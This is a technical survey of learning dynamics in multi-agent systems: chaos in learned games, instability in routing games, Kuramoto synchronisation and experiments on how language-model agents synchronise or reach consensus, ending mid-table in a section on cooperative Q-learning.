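### How common chaos is

Rock-paper-scissors with adjusted ties could be a special case. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) tested how typical chaos is by drawing the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 actions per player. The players used a step-by-step version of the same learning rule with β = 0.01. The outcome depended largely on how quickly the players forgot, measured by the ratio α/β, and on the correlation between their payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game, 0 when the payoffs are unrelated and +1 when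 the players always earn the same.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, later extended the analysis to positive correlations and larger groups. The combined results for two players are as follows.

| Players' payoffs | Fast forgetting | Slow forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | One fixed point | One fixed point, unless memory is perfect |
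| Partly opposed or unrelated | One fixed point | Limit cycles or chaos |
| Aligned | One fixed point | Many fixed points |

The bottom right cell matters for teams. Agents with aligned goals do settle, but the outcome depends on where they started.

In the most complex cases, a player might use an action often for a while and then almost abandon it, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs had quiet periods interrupted by bursts of large changes, which Galla and Farmer compare to the clustered volatility of financial markets. They also conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method. A player who recognised a limit cycle could predict the opponent and do better, but predicting high-dimensional chaos would require an unrealistic amount of data.

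It is uncertain whether real learners fall in the chaotic region. Pooled estimates from experiments with people suggest a ratio α/β of about 0.03, at which people forget slowly enough for chaos to occur in many random games. But the people in those experiments had only a few actions available. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two actions per player, though this chaos has few dimensions and so is less like random noise.

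Larger groups are harder to stabilise. Sanders and colleagues calculated that p players with unrelated payoffs and a very large number of actions settle on a single fixed point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so players in larger groups must forget faster to settle. With three or more players, even zero-sum games become chaotic over a range of memory lengths. The evidence for large groups is mostly mathematical because the payoff tables quickly become too big to simulate. The five-player simulations allowed only four actions per player, and the formula matched them only roughly.

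These results describe games without any structure, but people design markets and road networks, and their payoffs follow patterns. Congestion games are a stricter test because they are potential games, in which learning by very small steps always settles.

### Two routes and a large learning step

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models a very large number of drivers choosing between two routes. The total traffic is N, and a share x takes route 1. Travel time on each route is proportional to its traffic, and is (1 − b)Nx on route 1 and bN(1 − x) on route 2. The times are equal when x = b, which is the only Nash equilibrium. This split also minimizes total travel time, so selfish choices add no delay at equilibrium.

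Each day all drivers see both travel times and update by multiplicative weights with step size η. The weight of route 1 is multiplied by exp(−η(1 − b)Nx) and the weight of route 2 by exp(−ηbN(1 − x)). Rescaling and writing a = ηN gives the next day's share:

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

The parameter a measures how strongly the whole population reacts to a given imbalance. It is the learning step multiplied by total demand, so doubling demand destabilises the system as much as doubling the step.

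The slope of this map at x = b is 1 − ab(1 − b). A small deviation from b is multiplied by this slope every day, so it dies out only if the slope lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is therefore stable when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for b = 0.5. At a = 6 the slope is −0.5, so each day's error is half the previous one and on the opposite side. At a = 10 the slope is −1.5, and small errors grow. Starting with 60% of drivers on route 1, the shares are:

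| Day | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

At a = 10, the share of traffic on route 1 ends up alternating between about 86% and 14%. Drivers leave the crowded route together and crowd the other one.

For b = 0.5, nothing more complex than this two-day cycle occurs, however large a becomes. Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any other b, chaos appears once a is large enough. They showed that some orbit repeats every three days, which by a classic theorem implies orbits of every other length, as well as infinitely many starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. In simulations with b = 0.7, the equilibrium loses stability at a = 9.5, and as a rises further the traffic goes through cycles of two and four days before becoming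 chaotic. Even when the system is chaotic by this definition, most paths still end on a regular cycle at some values of a.

The ratio of total travel time to its minimum is 1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)), where Var(x) is the variance of the daily share around b. In the cycle at a = 10, the share is always about 0.355 away from 0.5, so total travel time is 50% above the minimum. As a grows, the excess approaches 100%. It cannot exceed 100% in this model, because the daily share averages exactly b over time, and a share between 0 and 1 with that average has a variance of at most b(1 − b).

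The problem is also easy to miss because, as in matching pennies, the deviations from equilibrium average out to exactly zero over time. A planner who looked only at monthly averages would see a perfect split between the two roads, even if they jammed alternately.

Smaller learning steps let the system carry more traffic before becoming unstable, but for any fixed step size, some level of demand destabilises it. The results extend to more routes, to drivers with different learning rates and to finite populations. But they depend on drivers changing routes at the same time, because agents in congestion games always reach an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, each to a better route.

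The exact form of the learning rule also matters. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied two agents choosing between two identical routes. When both agents start with the same strategy, one of their examples reduces to the map above with a = 10 and b = 0.5, so it produces the cycle in the table. They also proved that a nearly identical rule converges in every congestion game. This rule multiplies each probability by 1 − εC instead of (1 − ε)^C, where C is the expected cost, and the proof requires only that the multiplier stay positive. With the same ε and 60% start, it brings both agents to almost exactly 50% in one round. Textbooks often treat the two versions as interchangeable because their regret guarantees are the same.

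### How forgetting can prevent chaos

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) adds memory loss to the two-route model. Each day, drivers multiply the weight they give to all earlier travel times by 1 − σ. Setting σ = 0 gives the original map, and with σ = 1 only the latest day counts.

When a is large, the outcome depends on how different the two routes are. If b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), almost every path ends in a two-day cycle. Outside that range there is chaos. With σ = 0.25, the range runs from 0.43 to 0.57, so b = 0.4 falls outside it and forgetting only delays chaos until a is larger. With σ = 0.5, the range widens to between 0.33 and 0.67, which includes b = 0.4, and a simulation at a = 35 that was chaotic under perfect memory became a two-day cycle.

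Such a cycle is predictable but still wastes time. Forgetting also makes the equilibrium easier to destabilise. For b = 0.5, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 4(2 − σ), so the threshold falls from 8 with perfect memory (σ = 0) to 5 with σ = 0.75. Traffic at a = 6, which settled in the table above, would then oscillate forever.

This seems to conflict with the results for random games, where forgetting helped players settle. The difference lies in the size of the learning steps. When steps are tiny, overshooting is not a problem, and forgetting only pulls strategies toward the middle. When steps are large, the weight of past experience keeps drivers from overreacting to yesterday's traffic. At b = 0.5 the slope of the map is (1 − σ) − a/4, where 1 − σ is the influence of the past and a/4 is the reaction to the latest delay. Forgetting shrinks only the first term. A designer who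 shortens agents' memory to stabilise them could therefore get the opposite result.

### How slightly more exploration can remove an equilibrium

Learning programs usually explore, meaning that they sometimes try actions that currently look worse. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied exploration using the same equations as Sato and Crutchfield. They interpret the second term as exploration as well as forgetting, and the ratio δ = α/β as the exploration rate. The agents come to rest at quantal response equilibria, where each action's probability is proportional to exp(rᵢ/δ) and rᵢ is the action's expected reward. These equilibria approach Nash equilibria as δ falls to zero and random choice as δ grows.

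One of their examples is the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag pays only if both agents do it.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If both agents hunt stag with probability x, stag earns 2.5x − 1.5 more than hare. When both have the same exploration rate δ, a resting point must satisfy ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/δ. At δ = 0.36, one stable solution has both agents hunting stag about 85% of the time, and a nearby unstable solution has them doing so about 80% of the time. As δ rises, these two solutions approach each other, and at about 0.363 they merge and vanish. At δ = 0.37, the only solution left has the agents hunting stag about 2% of the time, so an increase in exploration of less than 3% takes them from about 85% to about 2%.

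Lowering δ again does not undo the change. The solution near 85% reappears, but the agents are now close to the other solution and stay there. When exploration has fallen back to zero, both hunt hare and earn 1.5 instead of 3. The outcome depends on the whole history of the exploration rate, not just its final value.

The same mechanism can also improve the outcome. If the agents' interests are aligned, enough exploration by even one of them leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does best against a partner who chooses at random. In the stag hunt, hare earns 1.75 against such a partner and stag earns 1.5, so the agents end up at the worse equilibrium. In another of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, and exploration moves agents there from the worse one. In a larger potential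 game with ten actions, one cycle of rising and falling exploration brought agents from all 100 starting points to the best outcome. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that both the gain and the loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the result also depends on when and how much each one explores.

### The evidence from language-model agents

Everything so far concerns simple learning rules. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen such dynamics in language-model agents. One possible reason is that these agents usually adapt only in context. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that agents in simulated economies do not gain new skills or strategies that last through the simulation. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment in which firms run by GPT-4 drifted toward prices above the competitive level,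 with no cycle or chaos.

The largest recent test of how such agents respond to change found that they responded very little. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents and 762 businesses. The agents worked, shopped and talked, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The simulation recorded every payment. In one comparison, some runs had few tourists and others had twelve times as many arrivals, with each run lasting two simulated weeks.

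| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% |

Revenue rose 4.6-fold, while wages and prices barely changed. In a separate experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and almost two weeks later they still held 96.7% of it. In the two-route model, instability comes from agents reacting too strongly to the same signal, whereas the owners in this town barely reacted.

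The agents also failed to learn from clear feedback. Their invitations to talk failed 97% of the time, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. They received thousands of error messages explaining this but kept sending invitations at a similar rate. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on any economic outcome, although the test used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed a moderate effect. Replacing the language model changed every outcome measured and increased movement between wealth groups by 62%. This suggests that the model's existing habits mattered more than anything the agents learned in the town.

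How strongly language-model agents react depends heavily on what their designers ask them to attend to, so the rare price changes in the study by Regmi and colleagues do not show that such agents are generally too sluggish for instability. Agents in that study called the price-setting tool only about 18 times among roughly 28,000 actions per run, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus were partly sticky by design. They did not test whether reminding owners that they could change prices or wages would have made a difference. In the pricing game of Bichler and colleagues, where setting a price was an agent's whole task, a language-model agent changed its price much more readily.

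Short runs can also miss slow changes. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' initial and final wealth rankings was 0.96, so the rankings seemed almost fixed. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted 26 weeks.

Regmi and colleagues were not looking for chaos, which would take a different experiment to find. The usual test starts two runs from almost identical states and measures how quickly they separate. But language models normally sample their words randomly, so even runs with identical starts drift apart. Chaos still has a precise meaning when there is noise, as *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* notes, but experimenters would need many repeated runs to distinguish it from the effects of random sampling.

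## Synchronisation models of interacting agents

Synchronisation models track where each agent is in a repeating cycle, such as the flashing of a firefly or the turning of a generator, whereas the learning equations above track how often each agent chooses each action. Researchers use synchronisation models to work out when agents with different natural speeds fall into step. The models appeal to designers of AI systems because they give a formula for the point at which this starts to happen. But using the formula requires knowing how one agent responds to another, and a language model's response depends on how software describes the other agents to it.

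### The Kuramoto model

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed the standard model in 1975. Imagine N runners on a circular track. The phase θᵢ of runner i is its position, measured as an angle. A runner alone would keep a constant speed ωᵢ, called its natural frequency. In a group, each runner also adjusts its speed to approach the others:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The coupling K sets the strength of the adjustment. Runner i speeds up if runner j is a little ahead, because the sine is then positive, and slows down if j is a little behind. The adjustment is strongest when the two are a quarter of a lap apart, and it is zero when they are level or half a lap apart.

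For two runners, subtracting one equation from the other gives dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ, where φ is the gap between them and Δω is the difference in their natural frequencies. The gap stays constant when sin φ = Δω/K. A sine cannot exceed 1, so K must be at least Δω. With weaker coupling, the faster runner keeps lapping the slower one. *On the Critical Coupling for Kuramoto Oscillators* (Dörfler and Bullo, 2010) extends this rule to larger finite groups. If K exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest natural frequencies, the group can settle at one common speed, whatever the frequencies in between.

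Below that level, part of a group may still fall into step. The order parameter r measures how closely the whole group is aligned:

r exp(iΨ) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ)

The i in the exponents is the imaginary unit. If an arrow of length 1 runs from the centre of the track to each runner, r is the length of the average arrow and Ψ is its direction. The value of r is 1 when all the runners are level and 0 when they are evenly spread, because the arrows then cancel. Runners at random positions typically give an r near 1/√N, so a group of 17 would have an r a little over 0.2 by chance.

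Pluchino, Latora and Rapisarda, in *Changing Opinions in a Changing World*, show how the order parameter simplifies the equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Kr sin(Ψ − θᵢ)

Each runner now responds only to the crowd's average position, with strength Kr. Order therefore reinforces itself, because a more compact crowd pulls harder.

*Synchronization in complex networks* (2008) sets out a consistency argument that gives the threshold for a very large group. Let g(ω), the probability density of natural frequencies, be symmetric with a single peak.

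1. Measure speeds relative to the average, so that the frequencies centre on zero and the crowd's average position stays at Ψ = 0.
2. A runner whose natural frequency is no larger than Kr in either direction can hold a fixed position, where ω = Kr sin θ. Faster and slower runners keep drifting around the track, and their arrows cancel.
3. The order parameter is then the contribution of the locked runners alone: r = Kr ∫ cos²θ g(Kr sin θ) dθ, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2.
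4. One solution is always r = 0. Any other must satisfy 1 = K ∫ cos²θ g(Kr sin θ) dθ.
5. Where order first appears, r is almost zero, so g(Kr sin θ) is almost g(0). The integral of cos²θ is π/2, which gives the threshold K = 2/(πg(0)).

The threshold is high when few agents have a natural frequency near the average. For normally distributed frequencies with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the threshold becomes (2√2/√π)σ, the form used in *Markers of criticality in phase synchronisation* (2014). That is about 1.6σ. With σ = 0.5, order appears at K ≈ 0.80. Solving the equation in step 4 for larger couplings gives:

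| Coupling K | Order parameter r | Share of agents locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 1.6 | 0.94 | 99.7% |

Increasing the coupling has no effect on r until the coupling passes the threshold. Just above the threshold, r grows with the square root of the excess, so a small increase in coupling makes the group much more synchronised.

### When staying in step has a price

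In Kuramoto's model, agents respond to one another automatically and without penalty. *Coevolution of synchronization and cooperation in costly networked interactions* (Antonioni and Cardillo, 2016) makes the response a choice. In its "evolutionary Kuramoto dilemma", a cooperator adjusts its phase toward its neighbours, and the resulting change in speed reduces its payoff. A defector runs at its natural frequency and avoids this penalty, but still benefits if its neighbours synchronise with it. An agent's payoff is r_l − αc/(2π), where r_l measures its alignment with its neighbours, c is its change of speed during one time step, and α sets the size of the penalty. After each step, every agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour's payoff was higher.

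If every agent interacts with every other, cooperation collapses. A lone defector among cooperators gets the same average benefit as the rest without the burden of adjusting, so others copy it until no agent adjusts and the group loses all order.

Agents in networks with few links per agent can synchronise if the penalty for adjusting their speed is small. Antonioni and Cardillo simulated 1,000 agents, half of them initially cooperators, with six neighbours each on average. When the penalty was small, the agents synchronised at a coupling slightly above the ordinary threshold, but not when the coupling was much stronger. Strong coupling forces cooperators to change speed sharply, and the penalty then outweighs the benefit. When the penalty was large, the agents did not synchronise at any coupling.

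The structure of the network affected how order failed. In a network that linked agents to others nearby in space, almost every agent cooperated when the penalty for adjusting was small, but they formed tight local groups that were not synchronised with each other, so the population as a whole was poorly aligned. With a larger penalty, a cluster of defectors survived and destroyed global order. Networks with a few highly connected hubs did no better than random ones, although earlier research had found that hubs help both cooperation and synchronisation when each is studied alone.

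Extra neighbours make synchronisation easier in the ordinary Kuramoto model, but too many can hinder it in the costly version. *Kuramoto dilemma alleviated by optimizing connectivity and rationality* (Yang, Zhou and Wu, 2018) found that order in the costly version peaked at a moderate number of neighbours: 18 when α was 0.07, 12 at 0.1 and 7 at 0.2. With too few neighbours, the pull towards synchrony is weak, and with too many, the network approaches the case in which every agent interacts with every other and defection wins.

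*Evolutionary Kuramoto Dynamics* (Tripp, Fu and Pauls, 2020) reports a more hopeful result for groups in which any two agents can interact. The roughly 20,000 neurons that keep a mammal's daily rhythm motivated the model. Each agent has a phase and either communicates, at cost c, or does not. Two communicators in the same phase each receive a benefit B. If only one agent communicates, both receive a smaller benefit b, which depends on how far apart their phases are.

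| | Partner communicates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent communicates** | B − c | b − c |
| **Agent does not** | b | 0 |

At each step one random agent dies and another reproduces, with better chances for agents that earn more. Suppose i of the n agents communicate, all in the same phase. The average payoff of a communicator minus that of a non-communicator is

D(i) = [(i − 1)(B − c) + (n − i)(b − c) − ib] / (n − 1)

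Tripp and colleagues compare the chance that a single communicator takes over a group of non-communicators with the chance of the reverse. The ratio of the first to the second is exp(δS), where δ is the strength of selection and S is the sum of D(i) from i = 1 to n − 1. The terms in b cancel because the one-sided benefit helps communicators when they are rare and helps non-communicators equally when communicators are common, which leaves S = (n − 2)B/2 − (n − 1)c. So selection favours communication when B > 2c(n − 1)/(n − 2). For ten agents B must exceed 2.25c, and for large groups the condition becomes B > 2c. The factor of two arises because a communicator's partner also communicates about half the time, averaged over all possible mixtures.

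"Favoured" here means more common in the long run, assuming new strategies appear rarely. Communication can be favoured in this sense without starting easily. Under weak selection in a large group, a lone communicator spreads more often than it would by chance only if B + b > 3c. With B = 2.4, b = 0.3 and c = 1, the first condition holds but this one fails. A group that already communicates is then harder to displace than one that does not, but either can last a long time.

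The two models give different results for well-mixed groups because they give free riders different payoffs. In Antonioni and Cardillo's model, a defector benefits from the same alignment as everyone else, but in Tripp and colleagues' model, an agent that stays silent loses the difference between B and b. For a team of AI agents, the practical question is whether an agent that ignores its colleagues' messages still gets the full benefit of their coordination.

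Agents that plan ahead can also fail to synchronise. In *Synchronization in a Kuramoto Mean Field Game* (2022), Carmona, Cormier and Soner removed the automatic pull and instead had a very large number of players choose how to move to minimise a cost. Synchronised Nash equilibria appear once the interaction is strong enough. But phases spread evenly around the circle remain a Nash equilibrium at every strength, as *Uniqueness of synchronized stationary equilibria in the Kuramoto mean field game* (2026) notes, and *Kuramoto Mean Field Game with Intrinsic Frequencies* (2025) proves a similar result for players with different natural frequencies. When the crowd has no common phase, no player can get closer to the others by moving. The even spread resembles the case of the two drivers who each toss a coin, and it may be equally fragile. *Synchronization Games* (Höfer and Soner, 2024) studies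 a two-state version in which the even spread becomes unstable above the threshold interaction strength. If players care only about their long-run average cost, however, there are also equilibria in which the population circles around the even spread forever.

All these results depend on how agents behave when they don't interact. In *Effect of chaotic agent dynamics on coevolution of cooperation and synchronization*, Chattopadhyay, Sadhukhan and Chakraborty (2021) kept the costs and the copying of strategies but replaced each agent's steady rotation with a chaotic rule. Populations in which agents had very many neighbours then retained some order and cooperation, unlike populations of Kuramoto oscillators.

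### Treating AI agents as oscillators

*Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mitra, 2025) proposes using the model to design teams of AI agents.

| Kuramoto model | Mitra's interpretation |
|---|---|
| Phase θ | Progress on the task |
| Natural frequency ω | Processing speed |
| Amplitude ρ (an addition to the basic model) | Workload, importance or influence |
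| Coupling ε | Communication between agents |
| Network of links A | Who can communicate with whom |
| Order parameter R | Degree of coordination, with 1 meaning that the task is complete |

Each agent has two equations:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (ε/N) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼρⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

dρᵢ/dt = ρᵢ(λ − ρᵢ²) + (ε/N) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼρⱼ cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The first gives agents with larger amplitudes more influence on the others. In the second, an agent alone would reach an amplitude of √λ. Mitra simulated ten agents with λ = 1, ε = 5 and normally distributed natural frequencies (standard deviation 0.5), then 81 agents in a hierarchical network. The agents synchronised, and Mitra concludes that stronger coupling promotes robust synchronisation despite differences between agents.

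These simulations use no data from AI agents. Nobody measured a language model's "natural frequency" or tested whether messages between agents have the sinusoidal effect that the model assumes. The result for ten agents also follows largely from the choice of parameters, because the simulation used a coupling six times the ordinary synchronisation threshold, which is about 0.80 for this spread of frequencies.

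The order parameter R can also exceed 1, although Mitra states that it lies between 0 and 1. Mitra defines R as the length of (1/N) Σⱼ ρⱼ exp(iθⱼ), which stays in that range if no amplitude ρⱼ exceeds 1. When the phases are aligned, every cosine is 1, and with all agents linked the amplitude equation becomes dρ/dt = ρ(λ + ε − ρ²). The amplitudes then settle at √(λ + ε), which is √6 or about 2.45 for these parameters, and R takes the same value. If agents have no link to themselves, the value is about 2.35.

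This error affects how to read the main result. Even among perfectly aligned agents, R rises with coupling, from 1.41 at ε = 1 to 2.45 at ε = 5. Part of any increase in R therefore reflects larger amplitudes rather than better coordination. Dividing by the sum of the amplitudes instead of N would fix this.

Interpreting phase as progress is harder to repair. Phases go around in a circle, so an agent that is a whole lap behind counts as level with the others. Agents that are all 10% of the way through a task also count as just as well aligned as agents that have all finished. Pluchino and colleagues met the problem of circular phases when they adapted the model to people's opinions. They let opinions range over an unlimited line, weakened the pull between people whose opinions were far apart, and measured agreement by how similar the opinions' rates of change were.

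*Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) explains physicists' standard test for whether a system can be described by its phase. A system left alone must return to a stable limit cycle after a disturbance, and the coupling must be weak. If both conditions hold, an experimenter can nudge the system at different points of its cycle, measure how far each nudge shifts the timing, and calculate the coupling function from the results. An agent that checks a queue every few minutes might pass this test, but one that writes a single report and stops would not, because it has no cycle.

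### Language models on a circle

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, instead kept the circle and let language models supply the interaction rule. Each of 17 agents had a position on the circle and a small natural motion, between −0.05 and +0.05 radians per step. At each step an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. A program then moved it by its natural motion plus or minus K. Nobody told the agents to synchronise. They saw neither K nor their own speed, and every query was stateless.

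The experiment varied how the program described the other agents' positions. It first sorted the positions into 24 equal bins and then presented them in one of three ways:

- **Moments:** six numbers that summarise the overall pattern, such as whether the others form one group, two opposite groups or three.
- **Centres:** a list of the 24 bins, each labelled with its midpoint, and the share of agents in each.
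- **Intervals:** the same list with each bin labelled by its two edges.

The lists of centres and intervals contain the same information, while the moments leave out fine detail. Ezaki and colleagues ran each description from the same six starting arrangements for 100 steps, using two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how many runs out of six ended with an order parameter of at least 0.9.

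| Model and coupling | Moments | Centres | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, K = 0.08 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT, K = 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, K = 0.08 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude, K = 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

GPT agents synchronised only when they read the summary, and Claude agents only when they read a list. The Kuramoto formula could not have predicted this difference, because it does not account for how the positions are described. For natural motions spread evenly over this range, it puts the threshold for synchronisation at a coupling of about 0.064, which both couplings in the table exceed.

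The failures also differed between centres and intervals. At K = 0.08, GPT's average final order was 0.71 with centres and 0.38 with intervals, where the agents often formed two groups on opposite sides of the circle. The two groups' arrows cancel in the order parameter, so an organised split can look like disorder unless researchers also calculate a second measure that detects opposite groups.

In a running population, each choice changes what the agents read next. To separate the effect of the wording from this feedback, Ezaki and colleagues froze 48 states from the GPT runs and showed each one to GPT in all three forms, 32 times per form. They compared how often it chose each action using total-variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The average distance was 0.34 between different descriptions of the same state, compared with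 0.09 between repeated measurements of the same description. It was 0.29 between centres and intervals, so the effect does not come only from the detail that the summary leaves out. Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash also changed their choices when the description of a state changed.

GPT's choices changed when the same numbers were presented differently. When Ezaki and colleagues put the six summary numbers into a table, GPT's probabilities shifted by 0.15 on average, although more than half of the states showed no change. Adding irrelevant text shifted them by 0.41, more than the average difference between the three original descriptions. The researchers tested these variants only on frozen states, so we don't yet know whether formatting alone can make a population synchronise or prevent it from synchronising.

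### Why the response to one group did not predict the outcome

Ezaki and colleagues also tested one obvious explanation, that each agent tends to move towards the others. They placed all but one agent in a single cluster, rotated the cluster around the circle, and recorded the remaining agent's probability of advancing minus its probability of moving back at each angle. In the Kuramoto model, the resulting curve is a pure sine. A positive sine coefficient means that an agent tends to advance when the cluster is ahead and move back when it is behind, which should bring agents together.

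For GPT, the coefficient fitted the results. It was strongly positive with moments, but for tight clusters it was negative with centres and close to zero with intervals. For Claude, it was between 1.23 and 1.28 with the two lists, which produced synchrony, but it was also clearly positive with moments (0.94 to 1.03), and those populations never synchronised.

Claude's curve for moments also had a large cosine component, which shifted it by about 38°. The main part of the response was therefore balanced when the cluster was well away from the agent instead of level with it. Ezaki and colleagues consider this shift a possible explanation but have not shown that it is the cause. A running population often forms several clusters, and an agent's response to one cluster may be a poor predictor of its response to two.

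In Kuramoto's equation, the pull of a crowd is the sum of the pulls of its members. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found signs that language models combine influences differently. Yang first measured how far an agent moved its opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, toward that of one neighbour. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved most, by 43% of any change in the neighbour's opinion, and Claude Opus 4.8 least, by 15%. Groups of six agents then debated in ordinary text. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with average spreads of 3 and 5 points, while the spreads in the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed between 59 and 76 points. If influences simply added up, the DeepSeek group should have converged most readily.

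How far an agent moved in response to a whole group's written arguments did predict the outcome. Across the 16 models Yang measured, those that moved more also converged more, with a correlation of −0.70 between this movement and the final spread. The evidence that one-to-one and group influence run in opposite directions is weaker (p = 0.07). The first result is still reason enough for researchers who want to predict a group's behaviour to measure coupling in the kind of interaction the group will have.

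The way an agent reads its surroundings may also limit the size of groups that can agree. De Marzo, Castellano and García earlier found that a language model shown its peers' opinions adopts the majority view with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is the size of the majority and β is the strength of its influence. Consensus requires β > 1. They also reported a critical group size above which consensus fails. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) points out that the formula contains no such limit, since a group of any size can agree for any fixed β above 1. The limit appears only if β falls as the group grows. The proposed reason for this fall is that models have difficulty detecting a weak majority in a long list of opinions, although they identify a strong one perfectly at every group size. Giving agents a count instead of a list would test this explanation.

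### Synchrony and success

Agents can reach a high order parameter without influencing one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of three small open models on a square grid, where each agent repeatedly read its four neighbours' answers, "yes" or "no", and chose its own. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of one answer as 2(h + Jk), where h is the model's own preference, J is the influence of each neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours giving that answer minus the number giving the other. The agents often aligned, but in all three models this was mainly because they preferred the same word. Neighbours had the most influence in Llama 3.1, where J was about 0.35 and h about 2.8 at the lowest temperature (the setting for randomness). By this formula, an agent would still give its preferred answer 94% of the time if all four neighbours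 disagreed. De Nobili concludes that under such conditions, agreement among many copies is no better evidence than repeated answers from one copy.

A shared preference cannot explain the synchrony that Ezaki and colleagues found. If every agent preferred to advance regardless of the others, they would all move around the circle without closing the gaps between them.

Genuine influence can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer. Yang asked groups of agents about facts such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71%), and gave the agents starting opinions that were too low or too high. Groups of Qwen agents moved to the right figure from either side. Groups of DeepSeek or Gemini agents settled near the average of their starting opinions, so a group that began near 15% stayed near 15%. The order parameter would be high whether a group agreed on the right figure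 or a wrong one.

Some tasks also require agents to be out of step. Agents that use the same server or road can overload it by acting at the same moment, as the drivers in the two-route model did. By contrast, generators on a power grid must turn at the same frequency, and agents that exchange files must work on the same version. Ezaki and colleagues are careful to treat synchrony as a measure of behaviour, not of success, because their agents had no goal.

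The order parameter r can't identify good coordination in tasks where agents should take turns. If 100 agents monitor a system in evenly spaced shifts, r is 0. If they choose their shifts at random, r is typically about 0.1, although some hours will have several agents on duty and others none. A designer who relied on r would see almost no difference between the two schedules, and raising the coupling to increase r would put all 100 agents on the same shift.

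## How agents with a shared reward learn bad or incompatible conventions

Agents that share one reward have no reason to exploit each other, and if they learn in small steps, their strategies settle instead of cycling. But they may settle on a poor convention because a better one looked too risky while they were learning, or on a good convention that nobody outside the team understands.

### How a changing partner misleads a learner

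Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied the first problem using Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After it takes the action and receives a reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores. For a single agent in an unchanging environment, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and λ shrinks slowly enough.

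An independent learner applies this rule in a team and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Because the teammates are also learning, the true value of each action keeps changing. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it means that the guarantee for single agents no longer holds.

Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game" shows the effect. Both agents receive the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number.

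| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A, but early in training they explore almost at random. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculated the value of each of Agent 1's actions against a random partner, shown in the first row below. The other rows follow from the payoffs.

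| Agent 2's behaviour | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
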